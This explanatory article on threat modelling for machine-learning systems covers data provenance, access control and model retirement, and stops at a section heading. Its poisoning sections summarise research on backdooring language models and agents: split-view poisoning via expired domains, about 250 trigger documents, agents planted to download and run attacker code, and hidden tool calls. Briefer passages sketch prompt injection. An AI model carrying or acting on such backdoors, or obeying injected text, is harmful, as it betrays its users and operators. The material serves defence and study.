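# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems: tracing data, access and retirement

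## What is threat modelling, and what does it cover in a machine-learning system?

Threat modelling means analysing a description of a system to find what could go wrong with its security or privacy, and deciding what to do about it. The description may be a detailed engineering drawing or a few boxes on a whiteboard. Teams prefer to start early, while the design is still easy to change, and to repeat the analysis as the design develops. Microsoft employees did much of the formative work between about 1999 and 2012. A machine-learning program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Threat modelling still applies to these programs, but there are new things to protect and new ways to attack them.

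The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which fifteen practitioners and academics drew up in 2020, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". It prescribes no method. Its list of mistakes to avoid includes the "Hero Threat Modeler", the belief that the work depends on one person's innate talent.

Most current threat-modelling methods are based on four questions, which Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

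A threat-modelling session starts with the question "What are we working on?", which the team usually answers with a sketch. "We" replaced an earlier "you", which made the questioner sound like an outside consultant. "Working on" keeps attention on the part of the system that is about to change, whereas "building" would invite a review of everything. The second question is "What can go wrong?", which executives and engineers can both answer without first arguing over what counts as a threat. The third is "What are we going to do about it?", and the answer can be something other than a repair. A team can reduce a risk, remove the feature that creates it, pass the risk to someone else or accept it. For example, it might decide not to collect photographs of customers' identity cards because protecting them would be too great a burden.

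The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto uses "good enough" instead of "good". Shostack, who helped write the Manifesto, grants that the softer wording suits beginners but thinks it distracts teams from checking whether rework and incidents have fallen over time.

### Assets, diagrams and STRIDE

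An asset is anything worth protecting. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, lists the assets of Husky AI, a small demonstration program that detects whether a picture shows a husky. They are the training and validation pictures, the public web interface, the stored model, the notebook file of experimental code, a key for Bing image search, and the server login keys. Any web service would have about half of these.

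Teams draw a data-flow diagram to see how assets connect. Its basic form shows external entities (people or outside systems), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. For Husky AI, the drawing would run from the image search service through a download process to a store of pictures, then to the training code, the model file, the web server and the user. Real diagrams quickly become large. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows for a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports.

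A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The book chapter *AI Threats* (No Starch Press) places one between the environment where engineers experiment and the production environment that serves users, to keep untested code and data out of the live system. For training data, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and its provider, and presents this as a change in how to view trust boundaries. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) questions whether anything has changed, because a team that includes its training data in the diagram will find the boundary there. On either view, the diagram should include the training data, which a team will leave out if it draws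 only the finished application.

Microsoft developed the STRIDE checklist, which helps answer "What can go wrong?". Its name comes from the initials of six types of threat, and Husky AI gives an example of each.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example in Husky AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An attacker poses as the image search service and supplies false pictures |
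| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An attacker alters the training pictures on disk |
| Repudiation | Denying an action after taking it | Someone replaces the model file and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | An attacker copies the stored model |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An attacker deletes the training pictures |
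| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond one's own | A malformed picture exploits a bug in the image-processing code and gives an attacker control of the server |

Analysts go through the diagram element by element and ask which of the six threat types apply. Tufts University, in its teaching material, recommends the checklist to novices, who might otherwise miss whole categories, but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. Some machine-learning attacks fit the checklist awkwardly. For example, a post on Embrace The Red lists pictures that trick the classifier under spoofing in its body and under tampering in its appendix. Researchers have since produced versions adapted to machine learning.

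### Informal and structured sessions

An informal session is a guided discussion around a sketch, with no required notation, threat catalogue or scoring. O'Reilly's *Techniques to Mitigate Security Risks* accepts either "a formal, structured process, or a simple meeting with stakeholders and experts", and emphasises hearing from people with different expertise.

In practice teams mix the two. Shostack describes people who talk around a whiteboard, then redraw the sketch as a formal data-flow diagram. Embrace The Red suggests informal whiteboard sessions with engineers, but asks them for at least one threat of each STRIDE type for every asset. The same post describes a Microsoft tool that generates threats from a diagram. It proposed 96 for Husky AI, including many repetitive ones and some that people tend to forget. A project can also become more structured over time. *Machine learning principles*,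 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends starting with a high-level threat model and refining it during development.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

In research papers, "threat model" usually means a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants, though "attacker model" is a clearer name for it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by these three things. The attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results, or extract private information. An attacker knows the training data and the model's design in a white-box attack, but can do little more than send queries and read the replies in a black-box attack.

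A researcher fixes these assumptions before the experiment, and the result holds under them. A team doing threat modelling must find out which assumptions are true of its particular system. A white-box attack described in a paper may be relevant even if nobody outside the team can read the model. The NCSC points out that if the team built its model on a public one, an attacker can study the public model to develop an attack, then try it on the team's private model.

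People also confuse threats to a machine-learning system with threats from it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* separates them with two sketches. A thief who copies a model is a threat to the system. When a criminal gets a text generator to write a phishing email, the threat comes from the system and the harm falls on whoever opens the email. O'Reilly defines threat modelling almost entirely by the harm that a model's predictions could do, while Marshall and colleagues cover both kinds of threat. Questions about data, access and retirement mostly reveal threats to the system.

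### The pipeline from collection to retirement

A pipeline is the chain of steps from collecting data through training and deployment to monitoring and retraining. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes it from raw data to finished application. A team first chooses its sources and copies the data into its own storage. It then holds raw files, records of its rights to use them and, often, credentials for the services that supplied them. Next, people or scripts clean the data by removing duplicates, correcting labels and taking out sensitive details such as card numbers. They may also add artificial examples. The result is a new dataset, so Google advises keeping a record of its lineage, the inputs and transformations that produced it.

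Training turns the dataset into a model. A training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each feature of an input affects the output, until the predictions come close to the desired answers. Large runs last long enough for hardware to fail, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which it can resume. Many teams instead start from someone else's pre-trained model and adjust it on a smaller dataset, which makes that model another asset whose history has to be traced. Evaluation adds test data, scores and, for large language models, human ratings of the answers, which are used in later rounds of training.

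The team then picks a checkpoint, usually the latest, and packages the weights with a description of the model's architecture. Applications either call the model on a server through a programming interface or include a copy of it. A deployed system has its own assets, including access keys, the hidden instructions that precede a user's prompt, and logs of queries and replies, which may contain private emails or source code. Some teams keep these interactions and train later versions of the model on them. Teams that do not will still have to retrain from time to time, because the model's accuracy falls as slang, news and spam change.

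Retirement is the last step, and NCSC covers it in a separate part of its guidance. By then there may be raw data, cleaned data, old checkpoints, packaged models inside customers' products, logs and working credentials. Somebody has to delete, archive or hand over each of these.

Some steps need more attention than others. O'Reilly's *Introduction* singles out those where data or models enter or leave the team's environment, such as when an engineer downloads pre-trained weights or opens a deployed model to queries. Most of these points are trust boundaries on a diagram.

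### Attacks on learned behaviour

Some attacks happen during training. In poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Security and Privacy*, a Carnegie Mellon University textbook chapter, describes a 2015 case in which an anti-virus company that collected virus samples through a web portal alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files as viruses to cause false alarms. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger with a chosen input. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, an image classifier gives the attacker's preferred label whenever an image contains a square of white pixels.

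An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the model as it is. A model *f* learns only an approximation of the line between, say, violent and harmless pictures. The attacker takes a picture *x* and searches for a change *δ*, too small for people to notice, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *o*, where *o* is the answer the attacker wants.

Model stealing means copying a model's function by querying it and recording its outputs. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If all the records came from patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the intent of its operator or user. The text can be well hidden. In a hypothetical example from Carnegie Mellon University,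 the wording in an uploaded image leads a moderation system to delete user accounts.

These attacks are possible because a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from data. To change the rules of ordinary software, an attacker generally has to get at its code or settings. In a machine-learning system, anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour, and may need no special access. Users who report harmless pictures as violent can shift the next version of a moderation model. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to make antisemitic statements within 24 hours of its release. Shostack + Friends Blog says its sketch of Tay probably gets the training mechanism wrong, but points to the lack of any quality check on the data coming in from Twitter.

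A model may memorise parts of its training data and repeat them, so a file of weights can need the same protection as the data behind it. A reviewer cannot read the weights like code, because there are far too many of them. Google recommends treating a model as a program in its own right. Correcting a model may require new data and retraining, which can take weeks or months. Vassilev and colleagues add that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, and that most defences are in use because they appear to work.

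Ordinary security failures remain just as damaging. In April 2020, according to O'Reilly, a misconfigured server gave access to the source code and training data of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

### Why start from data, access and retirement

Few teams have a specialist in attacks on models. NCSC cites research showing that many machine-learning practitioners do not know the weaknesses of the algorithms they use, and Marshall and colleagues observe that security engineers and data scientists rarely share skills. They wrote their guidance to help the two groups talk "without requiring security engineers to become data scientists or vice versa", but they give no measurements showing that it does. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, people working from STRIDE are unlikely to discover evasion attacks without special training.

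The argument for the plainer questions is that the people in the room can already answer them. Marshall and colleagues ask who can contribute to a team's training datasets. A Carnegie Mellon University course extends the question to everyone who can access or influence the labels, models, pipeline code and telemetry. The engineer who built the upload form and the administrator who hands out accounts can each answer part of that. Whoever looks after the storage can list the copies that will remain after the system is retired, even without knowing what membership inference is.

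## Where did the data and the pre-trained models come from?

A team can trace the data and models it did not make itself by drawing up a source inventory, a table with one row for each dataset, set of labels and third-party model. Each row gives the supplier, the date, the exact version the team took and its permission to use the item. The row also lists who could have altered the item before it arrived and how the team would notice a change. The entries below are invented for a team that built a picture classifier similar to Husky AI, starting from a public model.

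| Item | Supplier and date | Permission | Version | Who could have altered it earlier | How the team would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Image search service, 3 March | Service's terms; copyright in each picture unknown | Address list 2 | Each website's owner, or anyone who later buys its domain name | Compare each file with a fingerprint taken at download |
| Labels | Two contractors, 10 March | Contract | Delivery 1 | The contractors, or anyone with their passwords | A second person relabels a sample |
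| Pre-trained image model | Model-sharing site, 1 March | Open licence | Exact revision number | The publisher, and whoever supplied its training data | Check the publisher's signature; no check on the training data |

The immediate supplier of data or a pre-trained model is often not its original source. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that two smaller image datasets consisted almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en, a list of 2.3 billion web images with captions. A poisoned picture listed in LAION-2B-en could therefore reach people who had only heard of one of the smaller datasets. The row for a dataset should name both the download site and the datasets it draws on.

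Download dates matter because web content changes, and a team that learns of a compromise needs to know whether it downloaded the data before or after it happened. The version should be a fixed revision, since "latest" can mean different files on different days. If nobody can fill in a cell, the team writes "unknown" to mark a place where it relies on trust.

### Provenance and lineage

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and who has handled it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adds in its definition that people use this record to judge "quality, reliability or trustworthiness" (quoted in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, 2026). Lineage is narrower and covers only the inputs and transformations.

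For the classifier above, the lineage might show that the training set is the March download with duplicates removed, joined to the contractors' labels. The provenance would add that the pictures came from strangers' websites and that nobody asked the photographers for permission. A team can have a complete lineage for data it had no right to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about models trained on web crawls, where whether the developer obtained the content lawfully matters more than a list of web addresses.

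The lineage of datasets can be drawn as a graph. In *OpenDataArena* (2025), each node is a dataset and each arrow runs between a dataset and one that inherits from it. The project's software starts from a recent dataset, reads its description to find its parents, and repeats the process for each parent. If one dataset turns out to be bad, every dataset and model downstream of it is suspect. Tracing lineage this way is difficult because the descriptions are informal and vary in form. Incompatible tools make it harder still. W3C has published a shared format for provenance records, PROV, but according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), the vast majority of machine-learning frameworks write records in their own formats.

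### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function *H* turns a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single pixel in an image gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A curator calculates *h*ᵢ = *H*(*x*ᵢ) for each file *x*ᵢ and lists the results in a manifest. Anyone who later obtains a copy *x*ᵢ′ calculates *H*(*x*ᵢ′) and discards the file if the result differs from *h*ᵢ.

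This fails if an attacker can replace both the file and its line in the manifest. A digital signature on the manifest lets users detect that replacement. The curator signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly this text. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the signer checked the data.

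An append-only log preserves the order of events. People can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving a trace. One common design chains the entries by computing the value for entry *k* as *e*ₖ = *H*(*e*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₖ), where *H* is a hash function, *r*ₖ is the new record and ‖ means "followed by". Changing an old record changes every later value, so anyone who kept a recent value can detect the change. The NSA advises adding an entry whenever someone permanently crops, resizes or flips an image. Before every training run, the team should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop and audit the data.

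Carlini and colleagues propose public logs for datasets, modelled on the existing logs for website certificates. Without such a log, a compromised maintainer could give different customers different versions of a dataset, each with its own matching manifest.

A person has to write down some facts about a dataset, such as its purpose, how it was collected and what it leaves out. A data card is a short document that holds these facts. It describes the dataset as a whole, as *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* points out, and does not cover the origin and edits of single items, so it is little help when one picture in a million is suspect. Content credentials are signed metadata, attached to an individual picture or video, that record its origin and edits.

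A software bill of materials lists the code libraries in a product, and a newer AI version adds models and training data sources. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* is New Zealand's edition of guidance that Australia's cyber security agency led and several countries' agencies co-signed in 2026. It advises organisations to require both lists from suppliers and to keep them up to date. Purchasers still depend on suppliers to make the lists complete.

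### A worked example

Suppose a curator lists three pictures of huskies in January and a team downloads them in June. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.

| Picture | State in January | Hash in manifest | State in June | Hash in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Genuine | 7c1e | The website's new owner has swapped in a poisoned picture | b904 | Mismatch: the check catches the attack |
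| B | Already poisoned | 52fa | Unchanged | 52fa | Match: the check misses the attack |
| C | Genuine | e03d | The website has re-encoded the file, which looks the same | 19a6 | Mismatch: false alarm |

A team that follows the manifest discards A and C and trains on B. The problem with B, as NCSC-NZ warns, is that a hash verifies a file only against its source and does not reveal changes made before publication.

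False alarms such as C can use up most of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, an image dataset from 2018, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Strict checking would have thrown away the other 1.8 million. Few of those changes look like attacks. When the researchers searched the same dataset for altered pictures on domains that had changed hands, they found one case, a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. (They looked only at domains with more than ten pictures.)

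A perceptual hash would accept a picture that has changed only slightly since curation, but it would also accept a poisoned picture that an attacker has adjusted until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Keeping a copy of every file from the day of curation avoids the problem, but many curators publish only web addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

### Poisoning web-scale datasets

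Until 2023, most researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad data into a training set, and examined the effects. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could do this. They studied ten image datasets that consisted of web addresses with captions or names. The list of addresses stays fixed after publication, but the owner of each address can change the content there. The researchers called the resulting attack split-view poisoning because the dataset's curator and its later users see different content.

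An attacker can take control of images in a dataset without breaking into anything, by buying the domains that host them after the owners let them expire. From prices in July 2023, the researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the larger lists of image links. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by its release day enough domains had expired that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought those hosting 0.1% of it.

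To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and returned an error message to all of them. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

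A second attack targets snapshots such as Wikipedia's, which publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month. The copying program goes through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot will keep the edit after moderators have removed it from the live page. The researchers could predict most articles' copying times to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles, although rate limits and bans would reduce that. Copying in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles, since moderators take 2.5 hours on average to spot vandalism and 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.9.

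The maintainers of six datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, but users have to switch it on.

### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

These estimates gave the attacker's share of a dataset as a percentage. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

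The researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They normally trained each model on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, but used half or double that for some of the smaller ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack worked if the finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

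With 250 documents, it worked at every size. With 100, it failed. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up

250 × 1,680 / (20 × 13 billion) ≈ 0.00016%

of the largest model's training data, against 0.0035% for the smallest. The share fell more than twentyfold and the result stayed the same.

The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German at a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

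The figure of 250 documents applies to producing gibberish, a simple behaviour that is easy to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. They did not train the models they had poisoned in pretraining into assistants, so they could not say whether the backdoor would survive that later training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards.

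### Results from 2026

Later experiments addressed some of these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that a stranger posts in a website's comments would end up in a training set. They multiplied the probabilities that a crawled page has comments, that text extraction keeps the planted comment, and that the page passes the quality filters.

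0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do. The estimate is based on simulated comments and one public filtering pipeline, and the rate would be lower if websites blocked bots. The same method showed that advertisements are a poor way to insert poisoned text, because their text does not appear in the crawled pages.

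Getting planted text into the training data was not enough to give it a lasting effect. The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without it. Ordinary instruction tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points, though the smallest model kept a larger part of the effect.

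Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and all later training was clean. It consisted of ordinary-looking technical prose stating that a certain kind of file path called for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Given 32 tries at each test request containing such a path, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 92.7% of requests, and the smallest did so on 13.1%.

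An attacker would need far more than 250 documents to match that result, since 0.1% of this training set is roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with a rarer trigger that an attacker has to plant, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The experiments by Graf and by Hu differ in what the attacker planted and how the researchers measured the effect, so neither trend with size can safely be extended to commercial models.

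*SilentCall* (2026) supports the earlier finding about the number of poisoned examples, this time for fine-tuning. It used 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model to test whether poisoned examples could plant a hidden tool call (an action that an agent takes through outside software). No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where 750 would have been about half of the data. Runs commonly succeeded from about 1,000 poisoned examples. A fine-tuning set can be small enough for people to read, so 1,000 poisoned examples there are easier to find than 250 poisoned documents in a web crawl.

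### What the security agencies recommend

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners gives different advice for each type of dataset. Curators of lists of web addresses should publish hashes, download the content again from time to time, and remove or flag anything that has changed. Users should check the hashes and discard files that fail. Publishers of snapshots should randomise the order of copying or hold back each release until moderators have reviewed recent edits. For raw web crawls, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources for such checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

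For pre-trained models, the agencies want developers to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate has limited value because it covers only compromised material that somebody has already found.

The guidance's suggestion of adding clean training data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples now looks unlikely to work. Five months after the guidance, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents worked just as well when mixed with twenty times as much clean data, and *SilentCall* reports the same for fine-tuning. Training on clean data after the poisoned stage has worked better, though it did not remove the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted.

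NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page dates the supply-chain guidance, a revision of an earlier version, to 13 March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises the changes and lists quarantine and performance testing among the additions. To quarantine outside data, a team stores it on an isolated system, scans it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and only then copies it to internal storage.

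NCSC-NZ's edition pairs each risk with a question for suppliers, and a team can ask itself the same questions. One is "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" Some model files can run code as soon as somebody opens them, and attackers have uploaded malicious ones to popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks. The guidance therefore recommends preferring formats that hold only weights. It also recommends keeping a register of the model versions the team has tested and approved.

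Performance testing means checking that a model behaves as expected, both at the start and periodically afterwards. It can reveal crude poisoning or a gradual loss of accuracy, but a backdoor stays hidden unless a test happens to include the trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

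The 2026 guidance also states that the 2025 document confirmed real cases of attackers poisoning training data. The 2025 document says malicious actors use the technique and details its methods and costs, but it identifies no incident. Neither document gives measurements of how much its recommendations reduce poisoning.

### Does tracing help if the source is bad?

The main objection to this record-keeping is that data can have a known origin and still be untrustworthy. Wikipedia's snapshots have a known publisher, a date and a public edit history, but an attacker could still have planted text in them. Picture B in the worked example would also have had a perfect record from the day of curation.

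At web scale, even the origin of the data cannot be fully traced. NSA acknowledges that a raw crawl has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. A crawler can record a page's address, but the address does not identify who wrote each comment on the page. Filters cannot reliably find the poisoned text that these records miss, because the most effective poison in the experiments by Hu and colleagues read like ordinary documentation.

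Even so, defenders of tracing can argue that it limits the damage. If someone reports that a forum carried planted text from March to May, a team with records for each document can look up what it took from the forum in those months and trace it to every model trained on it. The team can then put an older model back into service while it retrains without the bad documents. A team with no records must either keep a model it has reason to distrust or throw out far more than it needs to.

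*TraceGuard* (2026) gives indirect support for keeping records of origin. It tests a filter that looks for poisoned examples in image-and-text datasets by their features, without using source records. In one test, half of the dataset was poisoned. The filter removed half of the data and caught 92% of the poisoned examples. A comparison method that was given the true proportion of poison also removed half, but caught only 51%. After retraining, the attack succeeded 4.4% of the time with the filter and 20.3% with the comparison method. Both methods removed the same amount of data, so the difference came from which examples they removed, and records of origin are one way to identify the right ones. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the filter can miss small sets of poisoned examples, which are the most worrying case given the document-count experiments.

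Recovering from poisoned data by returning to an earlier version of the model depends on conditions that often fail. Somebody has to discover the poison, and a hash or a log will not reveal it if the data was bad from the start. The team also needs a clean version to return to. This is realistic when the bad data arrived in a late fine-tuning set, because the model from before that stage still exists. In pretraining, developers usually shuffle the data, so poisoned documents are spread across the whole run and any checkpoint free of them dates from near the beginning. Retraining from there costs almost as much as starting again.

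Tracing is therefore most valuable for data that a team collects, buys or labels itself, where the records can be complete and retraining is affordable. For web crawls, cruder records can still guide filtering. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, which requires knowing the type of page a text came from but not its author.

A team that downloads a pre-trained model has the fewest options. It can verify that the file is the one the publisher released and ask for a bill of materials, but it cannot remove a bad document from training data it does not hold. If the data turns out to be poisoned, the team can only wait for the publisher to retrain or switch to another model, which the inventory should name in advance. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the provenance of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, but they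 consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since nobody can guarantee clean data.

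## Who can read, change or query the data and the model?

Data from a trustworthy source can still change after it arrives, so a team needs to know who has access to its copy and to the model built from it. Access control means the rules and mechanisms that determine who may read, change, query or delete an asset. To see what those rules allow, the team can make an access table with a row for each person, program or outside party and a column for each asset. The entries below are invented and continue the example of the picture classifier. A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person.

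| Who | Training pictures | Labels | Notebooks and code | Model file | Live classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | read | read | read, write | no | query |
| Lead engineer | read | read, approve | read | read, approve | query |
| Two labelling contractors | read | label | no | no | no |
| Data-preparation service account | read, write | no | read | no | no |
| Training service account | read | read | read | write | no |
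| Storage administrator | read, write, delete | read, write, delete | no | read, write, delete | query |
| Cloud company's support staff | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | no |
| Registered users | no | no | no | no | query |
| Anyone with the sharing link | read | no | no | no | no |

Label means attaching an answer such as "husky" to a picture without being able to change the picture. It has its own entry because some poisoning attacks alter only the labels. Approve means accepting someone else's change for use, and query means sending the classifier a picture and reading its reply. Delete is separate from write because far fewer jobs involve deleting files than adding them.

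The most reliable way to fill in the table is to copy the permissions from the storage, code and cloud systems. People working from memory may list those who need access and forget a contractor who left in spring, or a permission group that includes the whole company. The last row of the example comes from a link that somebody made to give the contractors access to the picture folder. The link works for anyone who has it, so one forwarded email could let a stranger in. "Unknown" marks a question for the cloud company.

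### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its work requires. In the example, the contractors can label pictures but not alter them, and the data-preparation account cannot access the model file. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security non-profit, recommends keeping sensitive development data in separate areas. Data engineers would have one area, the people who train models another, and application engineers a third, where they might read the training data but not change it. The training area can then have the strictest rules, so that an intruder in a less protected area cannot poison the data.

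Access to data is harder to control in machine learning than in ordinary software development. Programmers can usually test with made-up records and keep the real ones in the live system, under the strongest protection. But a model has to learn from real data, so the sensitive records are in the development environment, where people experiment and install new tools.

Federated learning avoids gathering the data in one place. Each organisation or device trains on its own records and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. No party needs read access to the whole dataset, so a single breach no longer exposes everything. However, every participant can now influence the model, so an access table would list each one with limited write access to it. OWASP also warns that a dishonest operator of the central server could reconstruct records from the changes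 that participants send.

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. The storage administrator in the example breaks this rule because they can overwrite the model file after the lead engineer approves it. A small team may not have enough people to separate every task, but it can still require a second person to approve the few changes that would do the most harm, such as replacing the model in use.

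### Proving who changed a model

Suppose the model file on Friday differs from Thursday's, and the log records that the training account wrote it at 02:14. That entry identifies a program. To trace the change to a person, the log also has to record which version of the code ran, who last edited it, who started or scheduled the job, and who approved the result. Hashes of the training data and of the model before and after the run show which files were involved. If the two contractors share one password, nobody can tell from the logs which of them changed a label.

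OWASP recommends taking a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment and at every update. The comparison should also cover the configuration files, the code that runs the model and, for language models, the files that determine how text is split into tokens, because a change to any of these can alter the model's behaviour.

O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* gives a hypothetical example from lending. An insider edits the program that passes applications to the model, so that an applicant aged 0 with 99 years at the same address always gets a favourable answer. The model's weights don't change, so their fingerprint still matches. Only a record of changes to the surrounding code would reveal the edit.

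People should not be able to alter the logs that record their own actions. In the example, the storage administrator could overwrite the model and then delete the log entry, unless someone else runs the system that holds the log. Even then, the log shows only which account was used, so an attacker with a stolen password looks the same as the account's owner. This is one reason OWASP advises watching for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours.

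### Indirect access

The analyst's row has a "no" under the model file, but the analyst can still change the model in four steps:

1. The analyst edits a notebook that cleans the training pictures, adding a line that draws a white square on some of the huskies.
2. A scheduler runs the notebook every night under the data-preparation account.
3. That account has write access, so it saves the altered pictures in the training store.
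4. The training account reads the store and builds the next model, which may learn to answer "husky" whenever it sees a white square.

Every permission in this chain is reasonable by itself. The analyst's job is to write notebooks, and a cleaning program has to save the data it cleans. The lead engineer approves each new model, but probably based on its test scores, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

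A team can search for such chains by drawing an arrow from *i* to *j* whenever *i* can alter *j* or determine what *j* does, then following the arrows outward from each person. The team can also use a matrix *A*, in which *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if there is an arrow from *i* to *j* and 0 otherwise. The entries of *A*ᵏ, the product of *k* copies of *A*, count the routes of exactly *k* steps. For the analyst and the model, the entry is 0 in *A* and 1 in *A*⁴, so there is no direct arrow between them but there is one four-step route. People can follow the arrows by eye on a whiteboard, and attack-graph tools automate the search for larger systems.

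The team can close the route by breaking one link. It could require a second person to approve a notebook before the scheduler will run it. Or the data-preparation account could save its output in a holding area, where someone compares a sample with the originals before the training account can read it.

Any library that the notebook loads runs with the notebook's permissions, so the library's maintainers also have indirect write access to the training pictures. A pipeline may depend on dozens or hundreds of such libraries, according to O'Reilly, and an attacker could hide harmful code in any of them.

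### What access does each attack need?

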